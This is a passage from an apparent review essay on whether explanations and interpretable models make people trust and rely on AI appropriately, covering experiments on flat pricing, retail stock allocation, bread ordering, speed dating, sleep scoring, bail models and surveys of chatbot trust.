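The second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten in case New York's prices had confused people, and produced similar results. The third, with 1,000 participants, measured the weight of advice. Again, people did not follow the short, visible formula significantly more than the long, hidden one. Telling some participants that the hidden model's predictions came from a human expert did not make them follow the predictions more closely either.

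Seeing the formula may have affected people's stated confidence more than their behavior. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people whose model had a long, hidden formula. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could easily have been due to chance.

These results are strong for laypeople pricing flats but may not apply to every kind of decision. Participants received a fixed payment, so ignoring good advice did not reduce their pay. They could also see all eight facts about each flat, which may have made a formula that used only two seem crude. In the first two experiments, they had already compared ten of the model's predictions with real prices, so they may have had less need to see the formula. Following a model more closely is also not always an improvement,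 since people who saw the formula were worse at correcting some of its large mistakes.

### Stock allocation at a fashion company

In a field experiment at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, employees accepted advice from an opaque model more often than advice from a readable one (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). The employees' job was to decide how many of each product to send to each store.

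Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT Sloan, that the employees made half of their decisions with advice from a readable model, which calculated a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, they had advice from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information about promotions and holidays. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the employees' first judgements.

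The employees accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and performed better with it, at least when they felt very uncertain about the decision. Brown reports that even where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the readable one caused stores to run out of stock more often, sell fewer items and earn less revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 people at the company, including 10 of the decision makers, and proposed two explanations. They call one "overconfident troubleshooting". When the readable model recommended something surprising, employees examined its reasoning, invented a reason why it was wrong, and overruled it. They overestimated how well they understood the causes of sales. They could not troubleshoot the opaque model this way because they had no reasoning to examine.

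The other explanation is "social proofing", in which people who are unsure what to do follow others' example. The employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and this gave them a reason to accept its advice without understanding it.

The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of opacity, because the two models also differed in their data, their complexity and the people who had helped to build them. An employee who knew that the readable model ignored a coming holiday would have had a good reason to change its recommendation. The models' similar overall performance only partly answers this objection, because they could still have been wrong about different products or weeks. Brown quotes the researchers as attributing the result to colleagues' involvement combined with employees' inability to question the model.

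The role of colleagues is interesting because knowing who built a system is also information about it. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a similar case in Vienna, where residents helped create a digital tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated detailed explanations of the calculations, but these did not make them much more willing to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking profit.

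### Explaining why and explaining how

*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) gave every group that had AI advice the same algorithm, which avoided the main problem with the Tapestry study. Its 609 participants played the manager of a bread shop and decided how many loaves to order each day before knowing how many customers would want. In each of 30 rounds, most of them chose a number, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then either kept their own number or switched to the algorithm's.

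The groups differed in what they learned about the algorithm. One received only general information about AI. A second read about the logic behind the algorithm's design, which explained why it made its recommendations. A third saw step by step how it calculated each recommendation, and a fourth got both explanations. A fifth got no explanation but could compare the algorithm's total profit with their own. The table shows how often participants followed the algorithm when demand was steady (450 to 550 loaves) and when it was erratic (50 to 950).

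| What participants learned | Steady demand | Erratic demand | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 40.1% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 41.7% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| How it calculates them | 29.9% | 46.1% | 37.9% |
| Both why and how | 33.5% | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| The algorithm's profit so far | 41.2% | 54.8% | 48.2% |

The paper reports an overall figure of 39.9 percent for people who saw how the algorithm worked, but combining its figures for steady and erratic demand gives 37.9 percent, which also fits its significance test better.

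Explaining why the algorithm made its recommendations had almost no effect on how often people followed them. Showing how it calculated them seems to have made people less likely to follow them. People who got both explanations followed the algorithm 9.5 percentage points less often than people who got only general information, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. People who saw only the calculation followed it about 7 points less often, but that result is less certain.

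Altintas and colleagues blame "computational overconfidence", meaning that people who see the steps of a calculation start to believe they can work out a better order themselves. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm would have. DeStefano and colleagues heard something very similar in their interviews, but in the Altintas study there were no differences in data or colleagues' involvement that could explain the result.

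Overconfidence is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly. Altintas and colleagues expected overconfidence to be greatest when demand was steady and the task looked easy. The results for people who saw only the calculation fit that expectation. They followed the algorithm 10 points less often than the black-box group when demand was steady and 4 points less often when it was erratic. But among people who got both explanations, the drop was 7 points with steady demand and 12 with erratic demand. Neither pattern was statistically significant. Another possibility is that the long explanation was tiring to read or made the algorithm look less impressive.

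Trust and reliance also moved in opposite directions in this experiment. When demand was erratic, people followed the algorithm more often but afterwards rated their trust in it one point lower on a seven-point scale. They probably relied on it because they had little idea what to order, and trusted it less because they saw even good recommendations lose money when demand changed.

### Seeing how the advice turned out

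In the bread experiment, participants who could see the algorithm's profits followed it most often, but the difference from the black-box group was not significant, and the researchers recruited most of the profits group four months later. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) more directly compared the effects of seeing results and seeing explanations, in two experiments with 800 and 711 participants recruited from different websites.

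Participants read details about couples who had met at real speed-dating events, including their ages and how they had rated each other's attractiveness and sense of fun. They estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw the same couples again with an AI system's prediction for each, and could revise their estimates.

Some participants saw no explanation, some saw which facts mattered most to the model in general, and others saw which facts had raised or lowered its prediction for the particular couple. Half of each group also learned after each answer what the couple had actually decided, so the researchers could measure the effects of explanations and feedback separately and together.

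Feedback increased the weight people gave to advice more than explanations did, and more reliably. Ahn and colleagues conclude that neither kind of explanation robustly increased trust. However, the margins of error for feedback and explanations overlap, so the evidence that feedback works is stronger than the evidence that it works much better than an explanation.

Both had modest effects on accuracy. The table shows how much the AI's advice reduced participants' average error in the two experiments combined.

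| | No explanation | What matters in general | What mattered for this couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 14.6% | 17.0% | 15.8% |
| Feedback | 18.5% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Adding feedback improved the reduction by 4 to 6 percentage points, which was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second. Adding an explanation improved it by 1 to 4 points, which was not significant in either experiment.

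Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoid a model after watching it make mistakes. Similarly, Ahn and colleagues found that when people had followed the AI and ended up further from the truth, they gave its prediction for the next couple less weight, but seeing results still had an overall benefit. The difference between the studies may also come partly from the choices people had. In the earlier experiments, they had to use either the model or their own judgement for a whole series of predictions. In Ahn and colleagues' study, they could move part of the way towards each piece of advice, so a mistake gave them less reason to abandon the AI entirely.

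Feedback, like any track record, is useful only when outcomes arrive quickly. On a dating app, it takes only days to find out whether two people met again, but a doctor cannot wait ten years to check a predicted risk of heart disease. Explanations are available immediately, even if they do less to change behaviour.

### When people get something they did not expect

An explanation may matter most to people who get a worse result than they expected. Kizilcec tested this in *How Much Information?* (2016) with 103 students in an online course, whose work was graded by other students and whose grades were then adjusted by an algorithm. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they got an explanation of how it worked. But the benefit disappeared when the system also gave them details of the grades behind their result. Among students who received roughly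 the grade they expected, the amount of explanation did not affect their trust.

*To explain or not?*, a Penn State study in the April 2026 issue of *Computers in Human Behavior*, found a similar pattern. In the study, 227 single Americans tried a dating website that the researchers had invented. The site told them that it normally found five "Top Picks" for each user, then showed them five, two or ten.

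People who got the promised five matches trusted the system without an explanation. Those who got ten trusted it more if they received a simple explanation of why there were so many. Those who got only two needed a more detailed explanation. People with ten matches were curious about the reason too, though the researchers had expected them to be satisfied. One of the researchers, S. Shyam Sundar, suggests that unexpectedly many matches might make people worry that their criteria are too broad.

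In both studies, people had little use for an explanation when the system did what they expected. The results differ on how much detail helps a disappointed person. This may be because Kizilcec's students could compare the grades they had received with the final result and find something to dispute, while the dating site's users had nothing similar. Both studies are also small. The dating study had only about 25 people in each of its nine conditions, so the exact amount of explanation that suits each situation is uncertain.

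This could help explain why some of the larger experiments found so little effect. Most of the flats Goldstein and colleagues used were typical, and the model's predictions probably seemed reasonable. But when advice surprised employees at Tapestry, they used their understanding of the readable model to reject it. An explanation can reassure someone who wants to know whether a system has treated them fairly, but a professional who already has an opinion may argue with it.

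People may also pay little attention to transparency before they have used a system. Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, asked 240 people how willing they would be to share personal information, on topics such as mental health and sexual activity, with a fictional sleep app. Participants read that a human expert, an interpretable AI or a black-box AI would process their data to give them advice. Their willingness did not differ significantly between the three.

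With about 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a description of transparency. Participants saw a picture of a decision tree or a neural network and read that people could or could not understand the system, but they never used the app or received advice from it. People who trusted AI in general were more willing to share their data, especially with the interpretable system, so a promise of transparency may appeal most to people who already trust AI.

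### Professionals who benefited from explanations

Some studies have found clear advantages for explanations, including one with professionals doing their normal work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark arousals in overnight recordings of patients' brain waves and other signals. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea.

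The scorers worked without help, with a black-box AI, and with an AI that showed how confident it was and which parts of the signals had influenced it most. Kraft and colleagues call this last version a "white box", but it was the same kind of neural network with post hoc explanations added. The scorers sometimes had the AI's suggestions from the start and sometimes used the AI to check work they had already finished.

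When the scorers used the AI as a final check, their median accuracy in identifying individual arousals was about 30 percent higher with explanations than without. They overwhelmingly preferred the transparent version, and seven of the eight said they would be willing to adopt the system with minor or no changes. Explanations also slowed the work. Most of the scorers preferred to have the AI's help from the start, which was faster than using it as a final check but had a less clear benefit.

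Eight people are too few to show how other sleep scorers would respond. The researchers also measured accuracy partly against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which gave its suggestions an advantage. Still, the participants were experts working with real recordings, while most studies of explanations use laypeople or simplified tasks.

The nature of the work may explain why these experts responded so differently from Tapestry's employees. A scorer who sees which stretch of brain waves the AI reacted to can examine it and decide whether it shows an arousal. An employee allocating handbags cannot check a sales forecast until the sales results come in. If this is right, explanations help most when they point people to evidence they know how to judge.

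Other research with clinicians gives this idea some support. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, clinically relevant explanations often increased clinicians' trust, while ambiguous or very technical ones could reduce it. They also cite an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate, and more receptive to an AI's advice, when it pointed out features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples. Ahn and colleagues mention a study by Panigutti and colleagues in which people were more inclined to follow a clinical system's recommendations when it explained them.

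An explanation can also make professionals more confident just by matching their own judgment. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment at a public employment agency in Europe. Counsellors judged whether each newly unemployed person had a low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for at least a year. They saw a model's assessment, kept it or replaced it with their own, and rated their confidence in the final decision. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six facts that had contributed most to the model's assessment, while those at three others did not.

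The researchers used the counsellors' decisions to work out which facts the counsellors already treated as important. When the explanation listed those facts, the counsellors became relatively more confident in the final assessment. Suppose a counsellor already believes that people over 55 struggle to find work. If the explanation lists age as a reason, the counsellor may take this as confirmation, although it shows only what influenced the model, not what causes unemployment.

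The experiment measured confidence, not whether explanations made counsellors keep more of the model's assessments. The researchers also assigned whole job centres to each condition, and with only six centres, local differences could have affected the results. But the finding suggests why average effects are often small. The same explanation may reassure people who agree with it but have no effect on those who don't, or even put them off.

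### What the pooled correlation means

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other:

0.196² ≈ 0.038

Differences in explainability account for about 4 percent of the differences in trust. Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability contributes to trust but that other factors matter too.

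Four percent sounds negligible, but this way of expressing the result can make a useful effect look trivial. If the correlation came from an experiment in which half the participants received an explanation, it would correspond to Cohen's *d* of

2 × 0.196 ÷ √(1 − 0.196²) ≈ 0.40

That is about twice the size of the average aversion to AI that Zehnle and colleagues found (−0.21). If one person were chosen at random from those who received an explanation and another from those who did not, the first would trust the system more about 61 percent of the time. An explanation with that effect would be well worth providing.

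It is doubtful that explanations have an effect of that size, because a correlation between explainability and trust can arise in other ways. If researchers ask users of a news app how well it explains its recommendations and how much they trust it, people who enjoy the app will tend to rate it highly on both, even if the explanations did nothing to earn their trust. In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets an explanation, so enjoyment of the app cannot produce the correlation. An average that pools both kinds of result is hard to interpret as the effect of explanations.

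Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other thirty used methods such as interviews and observation, so we cannot tell from the average correlation how much of the apparent benefit would carry over to behaviour.

The results vary considerably too. Atf and Lewis report an *I*² of 78 percent, meaning that roughly that share of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. They estimate that the true correlations have a variance of 0.009, which implies that 95 percent of comparable studies should have a true correlation between about 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability would therefore go along with almost no extra trust in some settings and a good deal in others.

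That range contains hardly any negative correlations, although people in the bread experiment followed the algorithm less when they learned more about it. One reason for the mismatch may be that Atf and Lewis searched for computer science papers that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust". The abstract of the flat-price experiments contains neither word, so the search could easily have missed even an experiment with 3,800 participants.

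## Whether explanations help people trust only when they should

An explanation that makes people follow an AI system more often is useful only if the system is right when they follow it. Ideally, people would accept its correct answers and overrule its wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis note that accepting every answer from an accurate system is not appropriate reliance, even though it can produce good results, because the user is only complying.

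Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts every answer. Another rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 5 of the 80 right ones. Rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so the second user gets 75 + 10 = 85 correct answers. The table compares these two users with two others. Overreliance here is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user accepts.

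| User | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Final accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Rejects selectively | 5 | 10 | 85% | 50% |
| Rejects 15 answers at random | 12 | 3 | 71% | 85% |
| Selective user after a persuasive explanation | 2 | 4 | 82% | 80% |

The random user is as sceptical as the selective one but does far worse. In the last row, an explanation has persuaded the selective user to accept 94 answers instead of 85. This would look like a success in a study that measured only trust, although the user now makes more mistakes. Measuring only accuracy can also mislead. If an explanation persuaded the random user to accept everything, their accuracy would rise from 71 to 80 percent, but they would no longer catch any errors.

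### What explanations add to accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people chose between options, such as labeling a review genuine or fake. People who had an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with this help would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without it about 64 percent of the time.

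Most of that benefit came from the predictions. Among about 7,700 participants, those who saw explanations as well as predictions did only 0.09 standard deviations better than those who saw predictions alone. At that difference, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52.5 percent of the time. The margin of error runs from 0.01 to 0.16 standard deviations, so a large average benefit is unlikely.

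Even the small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for example whether the researchers explained how they assigned people to groups and whether they left many participants out of the analysis. Explanations added 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Only four studies were high-risk, but without them the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison with no help did not show this pattern, so the doubt applies to the benefit of explanations and not to the value of AI predictions.

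The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for lists of influential facts, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for statements about what would have changed the result.

Haag's analysis measured accuracy, so it cannot show whether people became more selective or followed good systems more often. Other evidence suggests that few users are selective. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

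### A visible formula and an obvious mistake

The flat-price experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, also tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people catch its errors. They ended with two unusual flats, one of which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the flat's size, so the two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. Participants who could see the formula had all the information they needed to spot the problem.

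Participants who could see the model's formula corrected its inflated price for one unusual flat less than participants who could not. In the first experiment, people with a model priced this flat higher than people without one, and those who saw the formula stayed closest to the model's figure. The second experiment had the same result. People who saw the formula also estimated the sale price less accurately for the other unusual flat, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

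In the third experiment the disadvantage disappeared. Participants had priced every flat themselves before they learned anything about the model, and could see their own price when they gave a final answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the strange flat. People who understood the formula could also predict the model's inflated price for that flat, and may then have stuck close to that prediction.

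The fourth experiment tested the first of these ideas with 800 people. Some saw a red message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't see the message, those shown the formula again corrected the model less than those who weren't. People who saw the message moved further from the model's price, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

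The harm therefore depends on how designers present the model, and a one-line warning may be enough to prevent it. But even in the best conditions, the formula did not help people catch the mistake. This weakens the case for transparency, because the formula was the model itself, not an approximation of it.

### Explanations that hide the fault

People also use explanations to decide whether an organisation should use a model at all. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether misleading explanations could influence that decision. They first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which facts a bail model should and should not use. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court, and all of them rejected race and gender.

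The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. It predicted correctly for 83 percent of defendants. They also wrote three explanations of the model as sets of if-then rules. Each gave the same answer as the model for at least 97 percent of defendants. In the main study, 41 students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

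| What the students saw | Race and gender | Facts the students wanted | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

An explanation can leave out race and still match the model because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation that matches the model perfectly can mislead. Suppose two facts, *x* and *z*, always have the same value. The model predicts "risky" whenever *z* is at least 0, but the explanation gives the rule as *x* being at least 0. The two agree in every case, but if *z* is a fact the model should not use, readers cannot tell from the explanation that the model uses it.

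Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap between 9 and 88 percent is too large to be due to chance. The participants were also students answering a hypothetical question, not judges. Six other participants could explore how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one trusted it.

The experiment is a strong warning about post hoc explanations, especially when the company selling a model also writes the explanation. It also supports interpretable models, because nearly everyone who saw the real rules rejected the model, as they should have by their own standards. This task was easier in one respect than the one with the flats, because the students had to recognise a forbidden fact in a list of rules, while the flat buyers had to work out that an acceptable rule gave an absurd result in a particular case.

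### More transparent, more trusted, more often followed

Explanations may help people notice errors while also making the system seem more competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for both effects in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000 and could change their answer after seeing an AI's. About half also saw which facts had influenced the AI most. The researchers had tampered with some of the AI's input so that its answers were right only half the time.

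People lost more than they gained from this AI. On average, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Afterwards they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how perceived transparency was related to harmful switches, in standardised units:

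−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust in its competence) + 0.217 (through its responsibility) = 0.173

Among people who thought the AI equally competent and equally responsible, those who found it more transparent adopted fewer wrong answers, as supporters of transparency would hope. But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and people with those beliefs tended to adopt more wrong answers. This second pattern was stronger, so finding the AI transparent was associated overall with adopting more wrong answers.

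This is weaker evidence against explanations than it appears. The researchers randomly assigned who saw an explanation, but not who found the AI transparent. Participants rated the AI after the task, so those who had followed it may have been inclined to rate it favourably. Seeing an explanation correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105), which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The study is more informative about the attitudes that accompany overreliance than about whether explanations cause it.

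Mishra and colleagues also used car prices, but their AI was right 75 percent of the time. It combined an assessment of the car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications. Some of the 240 participants saw only the combined result, while others also saw the two separate assessments. Seeing them made people follow the AI more when the two agreed, whether the AI was right or wrong, but did not change people's decisions when the two disagreed. Written explanations raised accuracy by making people follow the AI more, but did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

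Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its two assessments agreed. The experiment shows that people will treat agreement as proof that the AI is right, even when agreement is unrelated to accuracy. It did not test whether people can use a good warning sign, because the disagreements could not have helped anyone find errors.

### Ranges and warnings

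Better explanations might help more. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, and the Court of Justice suggested that this kind of statement might satisfy the GDPR. Counterfactuals usually give a single alternative, for example that a house would have been worth €50,000 less with 90 square metres of living space. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 85 to 95 square metres.

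Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two with a list of influential facts and with no explanation. Their 236 participants first estimated the prices of 20 Dutch houses with the AI's help. Only the group with interval counterfactuals was significantly more accurate than the group with no explanation. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the intervals may not be better than the others.

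In the final part, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. When they had all ten facts about the house, people who had seen intervals chose the AI more often than people who had seen no explanation. When three of the facts were hidden, all the groups chose it about equally often. Relying on the AI was usually sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own.

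But participants had to make this choice before seeing the AI's estimate or any explanation of it. They could decide that the AI was generally good, or that a certain house looked difficult, but they could not catch a faulty estimate. Röber and colleagues also did not vary the model's accuracy, which they say future studies would have to do to find out whether the extra trust was justified. In the middle part of the experiment, people who had seen explanations were no better than the others at predicting the AI's estimates.

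Another approach is to tell people about a system's weaknesses. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for the risk of melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples, and three saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both, respectively. The fifth saw both and also learned that rotating or slightly blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer.

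People who learned about this weakness rated individual predictions differently from people who saw no examples, but not consistently. Their answers to a general trust questionnaire did not differ once the researchers adjusted for earlier differences between the groups. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they learn beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of lesions. The set explained about 31 percent of the variation in how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, while the introduction they received beforehand explained about 3 percent. Part of this gap arises because the AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the match would vary between sets even if everyone gave identical ratings. The set and the introduction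 explained similar shares of the variation in the ratings themselves, 6.4 and 5.4 percent.

People also got no better over the 15 cases at judging which predictions to trust. That is unsurprising, because they did not find out which were correct.

### What this says about experts and interpretable models

Defenders of transparency can reply that most of these studies gave post hoc explanations to lay users, whereas Rudin recommends giving experts and auditors an interpretable model. Their description of the research is fair, since Haag notes that post hoc methods dominate the studies in the meta-analysis, and the experiments by Matschak, Röber, Ventura and their colleagues all used them.

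The difference matters because post hoc explanations are often inaccurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) describes a test of several popular explanation methods on an interpretable model, where the true importance of each fact was known. About six of the ten facts that one method, LIME, ranked highest were in the real top ten, an overlap of 0.45 when the number of facts on both lists is divided by the number on either. If people gain little from such explanations, they may gain more from accurate ones.

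People who use interpretable models do not have this problem. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in research on explanations, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners. None of the nine who used only interpretable models reported using a numerical measure of whether their explanations were correct. The paper suggests they did not need one, because an interpretable model serves as its own explanation.

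However, an accurate explanation is not always enough. The flat-price formula showed exactly how the model worked, yet people who saw it still missed the model's mistake. Those people were lay users, but professional employees at Tapestry also erred, using their understanding of a readable model to reject good advice.

Experts do not always benefit from explanations either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a map of what had influenced the prediction. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant. This answers only half of the defenders' reply, because the maps were post hoc explanations. And the sleep scorers in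 Kraft and colleagues' study did benefit from similar explanations.

Whether an explanation helps may depend more on what people can check than on who they are. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking the AI's advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A law student can see at once that a rule mentions race, but a flat buyer shown a formula still has to notice that the flat is unusual and work out how the formula handles it.

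Interpretable models can make some checks easy. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a simple linear model that showed clinicians which facts had contributed to each prediction. If a patient's breathing rate had been entered wrongly, they could disregard the result. Clinicians could also distinguish patients using a breathing machine for long-standing sleep apnoea from those using one for sudden respiratory failure, which the model could not. Rudin has this kind of use in mind. But the paper does not report a comparison with clinicians who lacked the explanations, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

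Auditors, by contrast, judge the whole model and can spend days on it. The evidence for interpretable models is most encouraging for this kind of work. Reading the rules exposed the asthma problem in the pneumonia project, and almost all the law students who saw the real bail rules rejected them. But the pneumonia project is a single case, and the bail result comes from about ten students judging a fault they had already said they would object to.

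The defenders are therefore right that the experiments on lay users provide little evidence about auditing, but they have not shown that auditors reliably find faults by reading models. Researchers could test this better by giving auditors several models with hidden faults. Some auditors could read the models, while others could only try them on cases of their choice. Researchers would need to count false alarms as well as the faults each group found, since an auditor who objects to every surprising rule would find the asthma problem but also reject many good models.

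## Trust in chatbots whose workings nobody can fully explain

More than a billion people use AI, many of them through chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. The developers know how they built the model, but they cannot fully trace how it arrives at a particular answer, so chatbots are black boxes even to the companies that make them. Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean trusting it, and surveys find much less trust than the number of users would suggest.

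### Use and stated trust

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. About 66 percent said they used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 percent must have used it regularly without being willing to trust it. The questions covered AI broadly, not just chatbots.

*State of the Facts 2026* (Torres, 2026) describes a poll of 1,036 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in July and August 2026. Only 9 percent had high confidence in the reliability of information from AI, chatbots or search results, while 49 percent had little or none. Yet daily use of chatbots had risen from 6 percent of adults in 2024 to 11 percent, according to the press release for the same poll (AP-NORC, 2026).

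These figures do not prove that the same people use chatbots and distrust them. The poll included people who never use AI, and the 9 percent with high confidence could mostly be daily users. A Pew Research Center survey provides more direct evidence because it asked users themselves. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reports that 57 percent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

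People also have low confidence in some sources other than AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 16 percent had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the federal government's information about health care. This question was worded differently from the one about AI, but someone who doubts most sources may see no special reason to avoid a chatbot.

Estimates of use also vary. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 percent of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, while *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) puts the share who use chatbots at all at about half. Weekly users cannot outnumber all users, so the surveys must differ in whom they reached or in what people counted as use.

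### Why people use what they do not trust

Many questions that people ask a chatbot matter little, and a bad suggestion for dinner costs almost nothing. People can also check some answers. Suppose it takes someone 10 minutes to look up a fact, 1 minute to ask a chatbot and 1 minute to check its answer. If the chatbot is wrong with probability *w*, and the person then has to look up the fact after all, the average time is

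2 + 10*w* minutes

This is less than 10 minutes whenever *w* is below 0.8. A careful user could therefore save time with a chatbot that was wrong three times out of four, and would hardly need to trust it.

The calculation assumes that checking is quick and catches every mistake. But only 20 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, so checking cannot explain all chatbot use. The stakes are not always low, either. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) describes polls in which growing numbers of people use chatbots for information about their own health.

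Some people may trust chatbots because their alternatives are worse. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. They may have fewer chances to compare a chatbot's advice with a doctor's, or they may be comparing it with no advice at all. Habit also plays a part. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39 percent of users said they were becoming too dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

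In a small Swiss study, *Propensity Matters*, Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025) surveyed 105 ChatGPT users, nearly all of them students. Trust in ChatGPT accounted for 10.7 percent of the variation in how much they intended to use it. People who thought ChatGPT was competent and reliable trusted it more, but people who found it understandable did not trust it significantly more.

The second result is weak evidence that understanding is unimportant. The sample was so small that the study could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers added three links to their statistical model after the original version fitted the data badly. All the participants rated the same black box, so the study could not show how people would respond to a chatbot they could really understand.

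Mass use of chatbots is similarly limited as evidence. It refutes the strongest descriptive claim, that people will not use AI they cannot understand. It does not show how much they mind the opacity, because nobody offers them an equally capable chatbot whose whole computation they could follow. Companies and researchers can offer only a partial view, through text that looks like the model's reasoning or measurements of activity inside the model.

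### Whether displayed reasoning makes people follow a chatbot

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, with intermediate steps and apparent second thoughts. Unlike a post hoc explanation, this text comes before the answer and can affect it. But it is still output, and the computation that produces each word remains hidden. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of this reasoning text.

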